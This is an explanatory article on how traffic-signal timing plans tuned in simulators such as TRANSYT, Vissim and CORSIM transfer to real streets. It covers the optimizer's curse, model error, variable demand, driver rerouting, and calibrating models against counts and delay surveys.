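# Do traffic-signal plans tuned in a simulator work on the street? Calibration, field trials and the sim-to-real gap in evolved and learned controllers

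## How traffic signals are timed, and what it means for a plan to transfer

Timing traffic signals means deciding how long each stream of traffic at an intersection gets a green light, in what order the streams go, and how neighbouring signals are coordinated. A timing plan is the set of numbers that specifies these choices for a group of signals. Engineers usually choose a plan by testing candidates in a computer model of the streets, rather than by experimenting on the road. They often use a program that searches through hundreds of plans, then install one that scores well. Cities that use this method need to know whether the improvement in the model also appears on the street. Roboticists and AI researchers face the same question when they train a controller in simulation and then use it in the real world, and they call the difference in performance the sim-to-real gap.

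### Cycle length, split and offset

A plan for coordinated signals consists mainly of cycle lengths, splits and offsets. The cycle length is the time a signal takes to run once through its full sequence of phases, a phase being one turn of green for a set of movements that can safely go together. The split is the share of the cycle that each phase gets, including its yellow and the short all-red that follows. The offset is the delay between the start of one signal's cycle and the start of its neighbour's. *Signal Timing on a Shoestring*, from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), suggests that cycle length may be the most important of the three because it sets the rhythm of the whole system.

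The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) describes a scheme from Los Angeles that shows how cycle length, split and offset interact. Signals in the San Fernando Valley stood a quarter of a mile apart, which a car covers in 30 seconds at 30 miles per hour. Suppose two of them, A and B, are on an east-west arterial road, with A to the west. Both run a 60-second cycle, with 30 seconds for the arterial and 30 for the cross street. If B turns green 30 seconds after A, an offset of 30 seconds, the cars that A releases reach B as its green begins and don't have to stop. Westbound cars don't have to stop either, because those leaving B at second 30 reach A at second 60, when its next green starts. With an offset of zero, the first car from A would reach B just as it turned red and wait the full 30 seconds.

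A change in spacing or speed can upset this timing. If the signals are an eighth of a mile apart, the drive takes 15 seconds. An offset of 15 seconds then suits eastbound traffic, but westbound cars that leave B at second 15 reach A at second 30, as it turns red, so the engineer has to favour one direction or compromise. If the signals stay a quarter-mile apart but drivers travel at 25 miles per hour instead of 30, the trip takes 36 seconds. When cars fill the whole green at A, those that leave in its last six seconds hit the red at B. Real arterials also have unequal spacings, and cars from side streets may already be waiting at the next stop line when the main group arrives. The number of settings also grows quickly as signals are added. *Direct Signal Timing Optimization* (Rouphail, Park and Sacks, 2000) covers a nine-signal network in Chicago with 22 settings to choose: one cycle length,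 seven offsets and fourteen splits.

Engineers usually choose these numbers to reduce delay, the travel time a signal adds to a trip. A car that takes 50 seconds to drive a stretch it could otherwise cover in 30 has 20 seconds of delay. Stopped delay counts only the time spent at a standstill, so it is lower. A model's estimate of one therefore can't be fairly compared with a survey's measurement of the other.

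Delay depends heavily on the degree of saturation, which is the arriving flow divided by the capacity that the green time provides. Suppose a standing queue crosses A's stop line at 1,800 vehicles per hour of green (the saturation flow). Green for half the cycle gives a capacity of 900 vehicles an hour, ignoring the seconds lost as the queue starts up. If 720 arrive, the degree of saturation is 0.8, and most queues clear within one green. When it is closer to 1, a chance bunch of arrivals leaves some cars waiting for the next cycle. Above 1, the queue grows every cycle for as long as the demand lasts. Too short a green at one signal can therefore make the queue long enough to block the intersection upstream, which engineers call spillback.

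### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive control

A fixed-time signal runs the same green times every cycle, regardless of traffic. It suits closely spaced downtown intersections with steady traffic, according to FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*. It has no detectors that can fail, but it cannot respond to an unplanned surge. Cities usually store several plans and switch between them by time of day.

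Vehicle-actuated signals use detectors, often wire loops in the pavement. A phase starts when a detector registers a waiting vehicle, continues while vehicles keep arriving within a set gap, and ends when a longer gap appears or the green reaches its maximum. In semi-actuated control, only the minor movements have detectors, and the signal stays green for the main road by default. Engineers can also coordinate actuated signals by fixing the cycle length and offsets. Green time that the side street does not need then goes back to the main road, so the main road's green often starts earlier than the plan shows.

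Adaptive control goes further and recalculates the timings from current detector data. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* distinguishes it from traffic-responsive control, which only picks the best match from a library of stored plans. Some adaptive systems adjust the cycle length, splits and offsets in small steps. Others work on a rolling horizon. Such a system might compare hundreds of possible phase sequences for the next 60 seconds, carry out the first five seconds of the best one, and start again. SCATS, an adaptive system, ran over 4,300 signal sites in Sydney and the rest of New South Wales, according to Roads and Maritime Services' *Technical Direction on Traffic Signals in Microsimulation* (2018).

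The type of control determines what an engineer transfers from the model to the street. A fixed-time plan gives the same greens in both places, so any unexpected result comes from the traffic. With actuated signals, the greens depend on detectors, so a real loop that misses cars changes the timings. Under adaptive control, the engineer transfers a policy, a rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does next. On the street, those observations come from imperfect detectors and from traffic that the controller's earlier decisions have shaped.

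### A queue at a red light in two kinds of model

Macroscopic models treat traffic as flows or platoons (groups of cars that one green releases together). The best-known example is TRANSYT, a British program whose American version is TRANSYT-7F. TRL Software's *TRANSYT simulation model* explains that the program's traditional traffic model uses flows, such as 500 vehicles an hour leaving one road and 200 entering another. The model does not track individual vehicles. The program calculates until traffic settles into a repeating cycle and takes most of its results from averages over that cycle. Arriving traffic accumulates during red and drains during green at the saturation flow, a rate the engineer enters.

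The modelled queue takes up no road space. TRL Software's *Mean maximum queue part 1* compares it to a "vertical heap at the stop-line". Each modelled vehicle drives the full length of the street at cruising speed before joining the queue, while a real driver meets the tail some way back from the stop line. This has little effect on the calculated delay when queues are short, but it matters a great deal when they are long, because the modelled queue cannot block the intersection behind it. TRANSYT now offers other traffic models that represent blocking.

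A microsimulation moves each vehicle separately. In Vissim, a widely used German program, each simulated driver is in one of four modes: driving freely, approaching a slower vehicle, following it, or braking. Drivers change mode when distance and speed difference cross certain thresholds, which vary from one driver to the next, according to Park and Schneeberger's *Evaluation of Traffic Signal Timing Optimization Methods* (2002). Cars queue at a red light, and on green each driver pulls away after the car in front has moved. Saturation flow therefore results from the drivers' behaviour, and the engineer can adjust it only indirectly. In one version of Vissim's driver model, a single parameter strongly affects both following distance and saturation flow, according to PTV Group's *Defining the Wiedemann 99 model parameters*. A small error in estimating how closely people follow one another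 therefore changes the capacity of every signal in the model.

Arrivals and driver characteristics in a microsimulation also vary randomly from run to run, so engineers average the results of many runs. Park and Schneeberger point out that this averaging does not account for large day-to-day swings in demand, which an analyst has to add separately.

Lieberman and Rathi, in *Traffic Simulation*, argue that microscopic models could be more accurate than less detailed ones but may not be, because their logic is complex and they have more parameters to calibrate. American practice roughly follows that view. The National Academies' *Practices for Operational Traffic Simulation Models* (2025) reviewed guidance from 21 state transportation departments, 14 of which covered the choice of tool. They generally considered microsimulation justified on heavily saturated roads and where the layout or operation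 is unusual. Florida's guidance recommends simpler tools, such as the macroscopic program Synchro, for isolated, uncongested locations.

### Why engineers tune plans in models

Testing signal plans on the street is slow. With a 100-second cycle, an hour contains 36 cycles, and the National Academies caution that one cycle may not be indicative of the next. After a plan change, signals typically need between one and five cycles to shift to new offsets, and traffic can move much less efficiently while they do. A bad plan also puts real drivers in a jam. Park and Schneeberger give risk and time as the reasons simulation has largely displaced field testing, and FHWA's *Role of Traffic Analysis Tools* adds lower cost and less disruption. The case for simulation is even stronger for untried ideas. Lieberman and Rathi cite a proposal to hold traffic back at the edge of a congested part of Manhattan,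 which they could study in simulation without exposing the public to the consequences of failure.

To search for a plan, an optimiser proposes a set of timings, the simulator runs traffic under them and returns a score, and the optimiser uses the score to propose another set. This loop repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the scores stop improving. In TRANSYT the score is a performance index that puts an economic cost on stops and delays, as TRL Software's *Main Features* describes. An evolutionary algorithm creates each new generation of plans by keeping, recombining and altering the best plans so far. Rouphail and colleagues ran 625 simulations in such a loop in under eight hours on a single desktop computer of the day. Testing 625 plans on the street for one weekday rush hour each would take more than two years.

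The loop delivers a plan that scores well in the model, but the model may not match the street, and the score may not measure what matters. The National Academies warn that typical software focuses on total vehicle delay, which may not be the agency's goal. A search on average delay alone would choose a plan that averages 28 seconds of delay per vehicle with a standard deviation of 10 over one that averages 32 with a standard deviation of 5. Park and Schneeberger would rather install the second plan because it gives drivers a more dependable trip.

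### Three questions inside "does it transfer?"

Saying that a simulated plan transfers may mean that the simulator correctly predicts the level of delay, the change in delay when a new plan replaces the old one, or the ranking of plans. A simulator can get one of these right without getting the others right. The numbers below are invented and give delay in seconds per vehicle.

| | Current plan | Plan A | Plan B |
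|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Simulator X | 25 | 21 | 19 |
| Simulator Y | 40 | 32 | 33 |

Simulator X gets the level badly wrong. It also predicts that plan B would save 6 seconds, when the saving on the street is 9, although the percentage savings are close (24 percent predicted, 22.5 percent on the street). But it ranks the plans correctly, with B best, then A, then the current plan, so an engineer who used X only to choose a plan would choose well.

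Simulator Y matches the street exactly under the current plan, the only one of the three plans that anyone can measure before installation. It still makes a ranking error, because its estimates for the two new plans are each off by two seconds, in opposite directions, which puts A ahead of B. The city would install A, expect to save 8 seconds but save only 6, and probably never find out that B would have saved 9.

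Whether a simulator ranks plans correctly depends on how its error varies from plan to plan. An error of the same number of seconds for every plan cancels out when one plan's delay is subtracted from another's. A proportional error, like X's, distorts the seconds saved but not the order. The ranking can be wrong when the model omits something that affects some plans more than others. Rouphail and colleagues cite earlier modelling work by Park and others, in which TRANSYT-7F tended to select long cycles for oversaturated networks because these raised the apparent capacity of each phase and so lowered part of the calculated delay. The long cycles also made spillback and blockage more likely, especially between closely spaced intersections.

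How accurate a simulator must be depends on what the city is deciding. A city choosing between plans only needs the simulator to rank them correctly. If it has to justify the cost of retiming a corridor, it needs a reliable estimate of how much retiming would change performance. Checking whether a turning lane will hold its queue requires an accurate estimate of the actual queue length.

Several kinds of study address these questions, and some give stronger evidence than others. Theoretical work gives reasons to expect that the plan a search selects will look better in the model than it really is. Calibration studies compare a model with traffic counts and delay surveys, usually under the plan already in operation, so they mainly test the level. Testing a plan in the simulator that produced it adds no independent check against the street. Testing it in a second simulator, as Park and Schneeberger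 did in Vissim with plans from Synchro and TRANSYT-7F, shows whether its advantage holds under different modelling assumptions. Engineers can also record a forecast, install the plan and measure what happens, which tests the level and the change directly, and the ranking too if they install more than one plan. Before-and-after trials, and on-off trials that switch repeatedly between two control methods on the same road, measure the real gain whether or not anyone forecast it. Researchers use similar designs to study signal controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error on a numerical reward), robots, and AI models trained in simulated tasks.

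## Theory: why a simulator overstates the gain of a plan tuned in it

A search that scores hundreds of plans in a simulator and keeps the best one tends to choose a plan whose score is too good. Each score depends on both the plan's real merit and the simulator's error, and the top plan usually ranks first partly because the error favored it. The forecast gain is then larger than the gain on the street, even if the errors average zero across all plans. Some errors affect only the forecast, while others lead a city to install the wrong plan.

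### Prediction error and regret

A plan's prediction error is its real delay minus its simulated delay, so a positive error means drivers wait longer than the simulator predicted. Regret is the real delay of the plan the city chose minus the real delay of the best available plan. In the earlier invented example of simulator Y, plan A had a simulated delay of 32 seconds and a real delay of 34, so its prediction error was 2 seconds. Plan B would have had a real delay of 31 seconds, so the regret from choosing plan A was 3 seconds.

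A prediction error that is the same for every plan makes the forecast wrong but cancels out when plans are compared. When the errors differ, the search may pick plan A because its simulated delay is no higher than plan B's, even though B is better on the street. Real delay is simulated delay plus prediction error, so A's extra delay on the street (the regret) can only come from its larger error, and is at most A's error minus B's. For simulator Y that limit is 2 − (−2) = 4 seconds, and the actual regret is 3 seconds.

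*Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) bases a training method on the difference between predicting reality accurately, which is typically the goal of a simulator, and choosing a policy that performs well. In theory, for any real environment with random variation, someone could adjust the simulator so that the best policy in it is also the best in reality. Such a simulator need not forecast delay well. But finding the right adjustment requires measuring real performance, which a city that tunes plans in a simulator hopes to avoid.

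The forecast gain is the simulated delay of the current plan minus that of the new one. The search did not select the current plan for its simulated delay, so there is no reason to expect that delay to be too low. Any underestimate of the new plan's delay therefore increases the forecast gain by the same amount.

### The optimiser's curse

Runs of a microsimulation vary because each uses a different stream of random numbers, set by a starting number called the seed. If a search scores each plan on a single run, some plans get an easy hour of traffic and others a hard one, and those with an easy hour tend to score best. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that even when every estimate is unbiased, the option with the best estimate does worse on average than its estimate predicted.

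Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that can be restated in terms of delay. The plan with the lowest score, the winner, has a real delay at least as high as that of the truly best plan, and a score at least as low. So its prediction error, real delay minus score, is at least as large as the best plan's. Random variation between simulation runs doesn't change which plan is truly best, so that plan's error averages zero if the scores are unbiased. The winner's error must therefore average zero or more.

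The size of the effect depends on how many plans are compared and how noisy their scores are. Suppose all the plans are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors. Smith and Winkler calculated that the best-scoring of three plans looks better than it is by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the best-scoring of ten by 1.54. The genetic algorithm used in Chicago scored 25 plans in each of 25 generations, or 625 in all. The figure is about 2.0 for 25 plans and about 3.1 for 625.

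*Assessment of a Stochastic Signal Optimization Method Using Microsimulation* (Park, Rouphail and Sacks, 2000) reports an average delay of 15.6 seconds per vehicle under its evolved morning plan, with a standard deviation of 2.2 seconds between runs. If 25 equally good plans with that spread were each simulated once, the winner would look about 4.3 seconds better than it is. With 625 plans it would look 6.8 seconds better, an apparent 44 percent cut in delay even though no plan is better than the others.

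A real genetic algorithm should do better than that, because its plans are not independent draws and some really are better than others. The Chicago algorithm also carried the best plan of each generation into the next and scored it again with different seeds, so a plan that had ranked first by luck tended to lose that rank.

The optimizer's curse weakens as the real differences between plans grow. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original article in *Correction to*, recalculating the case of three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the spacing equals one standard deviation of the noise, the chosen option's true value falls below its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and the choice is right 73 percent of the time. At three standard deviations, the shortfall is only 0.07 and the choice is right 98 percent of the time. The shortfall is largest when all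 three options are equally good, but then nothing is lost by choosing any of them. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, also distinguishes the estimate, which is too optimistic, from the decision, which may be perfectly sensible.

Luck inflates the estimated gain less when all plans share it. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chooser then picks an option with a high estimate. If the two errors are always the same, the chance is 50 percent and the average disappointment is zero. Running every candidate plan on the same random seeds makes some of the luck shared, since an hour of light traffic then improves every plan's score. Some error remains, because a plan may happen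 to suit one particular sequence of arrivals.

The engineer can remove the bias from the forecast by rerunning the winning plan on random seeds that weren't used in the search, as Park and colleagues did with 100 confirmation runs. Because these seeds didn't affect which plan was selected, the new average is an unbiased estimate of the plan's delay in that simulator. It may still be a biased estimate of delay on the street, because every new run repeats the model's errors.

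### Model errors that a search exploits

A plan's score contains random error, which changes from run to run, and model error, which stays the same because the simulator misrepresents that plan in the same way every time. Averaging 100 runs cuts a random spread of 2.2 seconds to 0.22 seconds but does not reduce the model error. A search ranks plans by their total score, which does not separate the two errors. Suppose the model error varies between plans with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, again independently and normally. Among 625 equally good plans, the search would then pick one whose delay the model understates by about 6 seconds, and rerunning that plan with new random seeds would not reveal the error.

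Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) formalize this argument for robotics in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a policy tuned on several simulator variants that differ in quantities such as mass and friction. They define the "simulation optimization bias" as the expected score of the best policy for the sampled variants, measured on those variants, minus the score of the best policy for all possible variants, measured over all of them. They prove that this bias is never negative and that, in expectation, adding variants does not increase it. A policy can fit the peculiarities of a few variants more easily than those of many.

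In traffic models, the uncertain quantities would include saturation flows and turning percentages, and tuning on one calibrated model amounts to using a single variant. The proof also assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution as the variants. If queues in every variant stack up at the stop line, where they can't block anything, adding variants won't reveal spillback.

Sometimes the exploitable error is in how a simulator measures performance. Park and colleagues point out that CORSIM, the microsimulation they used, leaves out the delay of vehicles still in the network when a run ends, so it can understate delay in congested conditions. A search that minimises this figure could favour a plan that holds side-street traffic until the run ends. They minimised queue time instead. TRANSYT-7F's bias towards long cycles in oversaturated networks had a similar cause.

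### One wrong saturation flow

A small error in one input can produce a large error in delay, and the standard formulas show how. The Highway Capacity Manual, the main American reference for such calculations, divides the delay at a signal into uniform delay and incremental delay. Uniform delay is the wait that evenly spaced arrivals would have, simply because the light is red for part of the cycle. Incremental delay comes from random bunching and from any excess of arrivals over capacity. *Signalized Intersection Analysis Methodology*, from the National Cooperative Highway Research Program, sets out both formulas. For a fixed-time signal with random arrivals and no queue at the start, they reduce to:

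Uniform delay = 0.5 × C × (1 − g/C)² ÷ (1 − X × g/C)

Incremental delay = 900 × T × [(X − 1) + √((X − 1)² + 4X ÷ (c × T))]

Here C is the cycle length and g the green time, both in seconds, c is the capacity in vehicles per hour, X is the degree of saturation, and T is the length of the period in hours. In the uniform term, X is capped at 1.

Suppose an approach gets 50 seconds of green in a 100-second cycle, and vehicles arrive at 810 an hour for 15 minutes. With a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour, the capacity is 900 vehicles an hour and the degree of saturation is 0.90. Uniform delay is 12.5 ÷ 0.55 = 22.7 seconds and incremental delay is 225 × [−0.1 + √(0.01 + 0.016)] = 13.8 seconds, for a total of 36.5 seconds. If the saturation flow is really 1,650, the capacity drops to 825 and the degree of saturation rises to 0.98. Uniform delay rises to 24.6 seconds, but incremental delay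 nearly doubles to 27.2. The total is then 51.8 seconds, so a saturation flow 8 percent lower than assumed raises delay by 42 percent.

Whether the same error changes the best plan depends on which other approaches have it too. Suppose two approaches, each with 810 vehicles an hour, share the 100-second cycle, ignoring the time lost between phases. The model assumes a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour for both, but on the street one of them reaches only 1,650. The table gives the average delay over both approaches, in seconds per vehicle.

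| Green for the normal approach / the slower approach | Model | Street |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 36.5 | 44.1 |
| 49 / 51 | 36.7 | 43.2 |
| 48 / 52 | 37.4 | 42.9 |
| 47 / 53 | 38.6 | 43.2 |

The even split is best in the model, but on the street the best plan gives the slower approach two more seconds. The model therefore ranks the plans wrongly, though the regret is small, at only about 1.3 seconds compared with a prediction error of 7.6 seconds at the even split. If the slower approach fell less than about 2 percent short of 1,800, the even split would still be the best whole-second split on the street.

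Now suppose that both approaches manage only 1,650. The prediction error doubles to 15.3 seconds, but the regret falls to zero because the two approaches are still alike and the even split is still right. A model that predicts surveyed delay badly can therefore lead to a better split than a model with a smaller error. The example is limited because delay changes slowly around the best split at this intersection and the formulas leave out spillback. Where a queue can block the next intersection, misallocating a few seconds of green might add far more delay.

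### Demand that changes after tuning

Engineers often tune a plan to average traffic flows, but flows vary from day to day. In the example with a saturation flow of 1,800 and an even split, suppose that the flow is 10 percent below its average of 810 on half the days and 10 percent above it on the other half. Delay is 28.8 seconds on the quiet days and 52.4 on the busy ones. Averaged over all vehicles, it is 41.8 seconds, compared with 36.5 for a constant flow of 810. The busy days add more delay than the quiet days remove, so a model that uses only the average flow underestimates the plan's delay.

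The incremental delay term does not correct for this. Zhang, Yin and Washburn (2009) note in *Simulation-Based Robust Optimization for Signal Timing and Setting* that such formulas allow for random arrivals within a day, often by assuming that the variance of the arrivals equals their mean. Day-to-day variation can easily violate that assumption. They examined weekday morning peak flows over four months at an intersection in Gainesville, Florida, and found that the flows on the two streets varied widely.

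Tuning to average flows can also produce the wrong plan. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Benjamin Heydecker, who found that when flows vary a lot, timings tuned to the average can cause considerably more delay than timings that account for the variation. When flows vary little, tuning to the average adds little to average delay, though the plan may still do badly on the worst days. Tuning to the highest flow on record protects against a rare day but makes the plan worse on ordinary ones.

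Traffic also changes over the years. Zhang and colleagues report an estimate that failing to retime signals adds 3 to 5 percent to delay each year. Park and colleagues tested growth in CORSIM by raising demand by 10 percent. Their original plan deteriorated sharply, while a plan tuned to the higher demand did much better. When they ran the second plan at the original demand, its performance was somewhat worse than the first plan's but less variable. They therefore suggest tuning for more traffic than the counts show. If traffic falls instead, the allowance for growth was unnecessary, and real delay may be lower than forecast.

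### Drivers who change route

A better plan can attract traffic, but most timing programs take the flow on each street as fixed. Drivers may switch to a road when they notice it has become faster. In the running example, 40 extra vehicles an hour on the approach would raise its delay from 36.5 to 42.9 seconds, enough to cancel a saving of 6 seconds. The new plan would also no longer match the traffic it serves. The streets the extra drivers left would become quieter, so the city as a whole might lose less than the retimed road does.

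Teklu, Sumalee and Watling (2007), in *A Genetic Algorithm Approach for Optimising Traffic Control Signals Considering Routing*, treat this as a two-level problem. At the upper level, a planner picks the timings that minimise total travel time. At the lower level, drivers switch routes until no one can shorten their trip by switching again, a condition known as user equilibrium. The planner has to judge each candidate plan by the traffic it would produce rather than by existing traffic counts.

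They applied a genetic algorithm to a model of the English city of Chester with 75 signalised junctions, and compared it with a conventional method that takes the flows as given and minimises delay at each junction. Starting from the genetic algorithm's best cycle length and flows, the conventional method set the greens and offsets, and the modelled drivers then chose their routes again. Total travel time rose by 0.5 million vehicle-seconds an hour, counting larger vehicles as several cars. That is an increase of about 1 percent, or some 23 seconds per trip. Part of it may come from optimising each junction separately rather than from taking the flows as given, since the conventional method does both.

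The benefit of anticipating drivers' responses grew with congestion. At current demand, the genetic algorithm did slightly worse than the conventional method on average over ten runs, although its best run did better. At higher demand, it did clearly better. These results all come from one model, which also supplied the drivers' responses. Teklu and colleagues do cite field evidence that drivers rerouted when area-wide signal control was introduced in Glasgow in the 1960s.

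### What the remedies cost

Rerunning the winning plan with new random seeds is the remedy that takes the least computing. A hundred such runs after a search of 625 add 16 percent. They correct the forecast for the winner but don't help the search choose a better plan, which would require more runs of every candidate. Giving each plan 25 runs instead of one would cut the noise to a fifth, but the search would grow from 625 runs to 15,625, or from about eight hours to 200 on the computer Park and colleagues used.

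Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimate instead, by combining it with what the decision-maker would have expected beforehand. If a simulator predicts a saving of 10 seconds and earlier retimings typically saved 4, a city that trusts both equally should expect 7. This takes almost no computing, but it requires a record of what earlier retimings achieved and how far off their forecasts were. Ben-Haim objects that the method needs probabilities it doesn't supply.

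Robust optimisation deals with variable demand by scoring each plan on many traffic patterns. *Simulation-Based Robust Optimization for Signal Timing & Setting* (2013), by Zhang and colleagues, gives each pattern a probability and uses a genetic algorithm to minimise the average delay in the worst cases, for example the worst tenth. It reports that, in the CORSIM simulator, the resulting plans cut average delay by about 20 percent and delay in the worst cases by 18 percent, compared with traditional plans. A method aimed at the worst cases does not have to improve average delay overall, and some of that improvement may simply mean that the traditional plans were poor.

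Engineers can weight the bad days in several ways. Yin (2008), in *Robust optimal traffic signal timing*, offers three models. Some reduce sensitivity to fluctuations, and others guard against the worst case. *Metaheuristic approach for designing robust traffic signal timings* starts from the best plan for each demand pattern and uses the performance of those plans to find one plan that serves every pattern. On a simulated arterial, that plan outperformed one tuned to average demand and two established robust methods. Each approach needs flow data from many days, and the number of simulations grows with the number of patterns. A less demanding rule is to tune to the 90th percentile of the counts, but Zhang and colleagues warn that estimates of extreme values are often unreliable.

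A planner can also penalise variability directly. Chen, Osorio and Santos (2019), in *Simulation-based travel time reliable signal control*, minimise average travel time plus a weight times its standard deviation. The weight is the number of extra seconds of average travel time drivers would accept to reduce the standard deviation by one second, and analysts estimate it from travel surveys. The steadier of Park and Schneeberger's two plans had an average delay 4 seconds higher than the other's and a standard deviation 5 seconds lower. If the same rule applies to delay, the steadier plan is better only when the weight is above 0.8.

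This method also needs more computing time, because a standard deviation takes more runs to estimate than an average. With ten runs, the estimated standard deviation is still uncertain by roughly a quarter. Because microsimulations are slow, Chen and colleagues use a simpler mathematical model of the network to guide the search towards promising plans. Low variance doesn't protect against model error, since a simulator can be wrong by the same amount in every run.

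Rerouting takes the most computation to include. To score each plan, Teklu and colleagues had to run the traffic model until its drivers had settled on their routes, and a single search scored about 4,500 plans. They also recommend repeating the search from several random starting points, which adds to the computation.

### How large is the gap?

These results prove that a simulator overstates the gain on average, but they don't give the size of the gap at a real intersection. They also assume that the estimate for each plan, taken alone, is right on average, which may not hold for a traffic model. A model that makes every queue too long, for example, could understate the benefit of retiming by more than selection overstates it.

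Estimating the size of the optimiser's curse requires the standard deviation of the errors in predicted delay. An engineer can measure the random part by rerunning the simulator. The part due to model error is the spread of prediction errors across plans, which an engineer can measure only by installing several plans on the street and recording the delay under each.

There is also no general theory of when a traffic-flow model can be trusted outside the conditions in which someone has checked it. *Workshop on Statistical Approaches for the Evaluation of Complex Computer Models* (Berk, Bickel and colleagues, 2002) summarises a talk in which the physicist William Press sorted computer models by how well their foundations are understood. He classed traffic-flow models as "emergent", meaning that jams and waves arise from simple rules for individual vehicles. He warned that users of such models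 are vulnerable to self-deception.

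## How a simulator is calibrated against counts and delay surveys

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches measurements from the street. Validation means comparing the adjusted model's output with measurements held back from calibration. Engineers normally do both while the old timing plan is still running. How much they can learn about a new plan from a good result depends on what they measured, which parameters they changed, and how much error the acceptance rules allow.

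### Measurements on the street

A signal model needs turning counts, the number of vehicles that go left, straight on or right from each approach. People usually count these vehicles at the roadside or from video, on a single day and in 15-minute intervals. Automatic counters, such as rubber tubes across the road, loops in the pavement or radar, can run for weeks. The British Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M1.2 Data Sources and Surveys* (2024) gives margins of error for engineers to assume when they can't calculate their own. For all vehicles together, the 95 percent confidence interval is ±5 percent for an automatic count and ±10 percent for a manual one. Manual counts of particular vehicle types are much less certain, at ±24 percent for light goods vehicles and ±28 percent for other goods vehicles. The automatic figure applies to tubes. Loops and cameras may be more accurate, but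 there is little definitive work on the accuracy of automatic counters.

A 10 percent margin matters on a busy approach. If the green time provides a capacity of 1,050 vehicles an hour and a manual count finds 850, the degree of saturation is 0.81, but with that margin on the count it could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. The margin is wider for periods shorter than a day, and a timing plan usually serves a shorter period, such as the morning peak. The Department for Transport therefore suggests backing up a one-day turning count with two weeks of automatic counts, which also show whether the survey day was typical.

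A counter's position can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose 960 vehicles an hour arrive at a signal that can serve 900. A counter at the stop line records only the 900 that get through. A model with an input of 900 has a long but fairly stable queue, while the real queue grows by 60 vehicles every hour. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling* (2026) recommends counting arrivals beyond the back of the queue instead, so the engineer has to know roughly how far the queue reaches before ordering the survey.

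Surveyors measure saturation flow by timing cars as they cross the stop line from a standing queue, leaving out the first few, which are still getting up to speed. If the third car crosses 8 seconds into the green and the tenth crosses at 22 seconds, seven cars have followed at an average interval of 2 seconds, or 1,800 vehicles per hour of green. If the tenth car had crossed one second later, the figure would have been 1,680, so the surveyor has to average many cycles. Main Roads Western Australia's *Saturation Flow Information* is largely intended to make different surveyors measure in the same way. It describes accurate measurement as critical because saturation flow affects capacity, delay, queues and degree of saturation.

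A survey team can measure travel times by driving the route repeatedly, matching number plates between two cameras, or buying location data from vehicles with GPS. For a survey car, the Department for Transport recommends starting with four runs, preferably on different days, and adding more until the 95 percent confidence interval of the average is within ±10 percent. Some urban routes never reach that precision, and the surveyor may then stop after 12 runs and record the problem. GPS data cover many more days but may come from a small and unrepresentative sample of vehicles. Some commercial products also give only one average time for each stretch of road, without separating lanes or turns, so if through traffic moves freely while left-turning cars wait two cycles, the average matches neither group's travel time.

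Delay takes more work to measure because no device at the stop line records it directly. A common survey method is to count the stopped vehicles in the queue at regular intervals. If an observer counts every 15 seconds for a quarter of an hour and the counts add up to 400, the vehicles waited about 400 × 15 = 6,000 seconds in total. Divided among 200 vehicles, that is 30 seconds each. The result is close to stopped delay and leaves out time lost in braking and accelerating. FHWA points out that stopped time along a whole route is harder to obtain because it requires tracking individual vehicles. Analysts may add up the figures for separate links instead.

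Queue length has no single definition. A surveyor may include cars rolling slowly towards the back of the queue, while the software may count only those below a certain speed. FHWA warns that "delay" and "queues" also have different meanings in microsimulation and in the Highway Capacity Manual, and that analysts must reconcile both with the field data. Because of these difficulties, the Department for Transport treats queues as a visual check. Modellers plot observed and simulated queues, for example every five minutes, and compare where and when they build up and clear.

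The model also needs the signal timings that drivers actually experienced. With a fixed-time plan, these are in the city's records. With actuated or adaptive control, the greens change from cycle to cycle, so the engineer needs logs. Main Roads Western Australia's modelling guidelines, *Operational Modelling*, include an appendix on extracting timings from the adaptive system SCATS. The Department for Transport suggests using such logs to check that each phase gets a similar amount of green in the simulator and on the street. It also permits modellers to replace adaptive control with average fixed timings in some cases. This is riskier in a study of new timings, because the averages come from the old settings.

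### Choosing and adjusting the parameters

Before calibration, the engineer checks the model for mistakes, such as a missing turning lane or a signal phase that serves the wrong movement, because calibration may hide them. For example, a model that lacks a lane has too little capacity, but its totals can still match the real ones if simulated drivers follow one another unrealistically closely. A useful way to find such mistakes is to run the model at about 75 percent of full demand and look for queues that should not be there.

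The engineer then decides which parameters to adjust. *13.5 Calibration*, guidance from the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT), lists the usual ones for several programs. In Vissim they include the distance drivers keep when stationary, the time gap they keep when moving, the speeds they would choose on an empty road, and how far before a turn they start changing lanes. The default for that last distance is 656 feet, which may make simulated drivers change lanes too late and hold up the traffic behind them. In CORSIM, the parameters for city streets include the average interval between cars leaving a queue, the time the first driver takes to start, and the gap a turning driver will accept in oncoming traffic.

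Engineers commonly match capacity at the bottlenecks first, then traffic volumes, then travel times and queues. Within each step, they adjust parameters that apply to the whole network before those that apply to a single street, because with a separate adjustment for every street they could match almost any set of counts, including wrong ones. Local adjustments are sometimes right, for instance where parked vans slow one approach.

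Some parameters barely affect traffic under the old plan. CORSIM, for example, has a parameter for the probability that a driver enters an intersection when the queue ahead leaves no room to clear it. If queues seldom reach that far today, the survey contains almost no information about this behaviour, and the engineer will probably keep the default. A new plan with a longer cycle could create such queues every few minutes, and its simulated delay would then depend on that unchecked value.

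Trying every combination of parameter values quickly becomes impractical. Six parameters with five values each give 15,625 combinations, and each combination needs several runs. Park and Schneeberger instead used Latin hypercube sampling to calibrate a Vissim model of Route 50 in Fairfax, Virginia, before using the model to compare timing plans. The method divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are samples and uses every slice once. A hundred samples then cover the full range of all six parameters, though not every combination.

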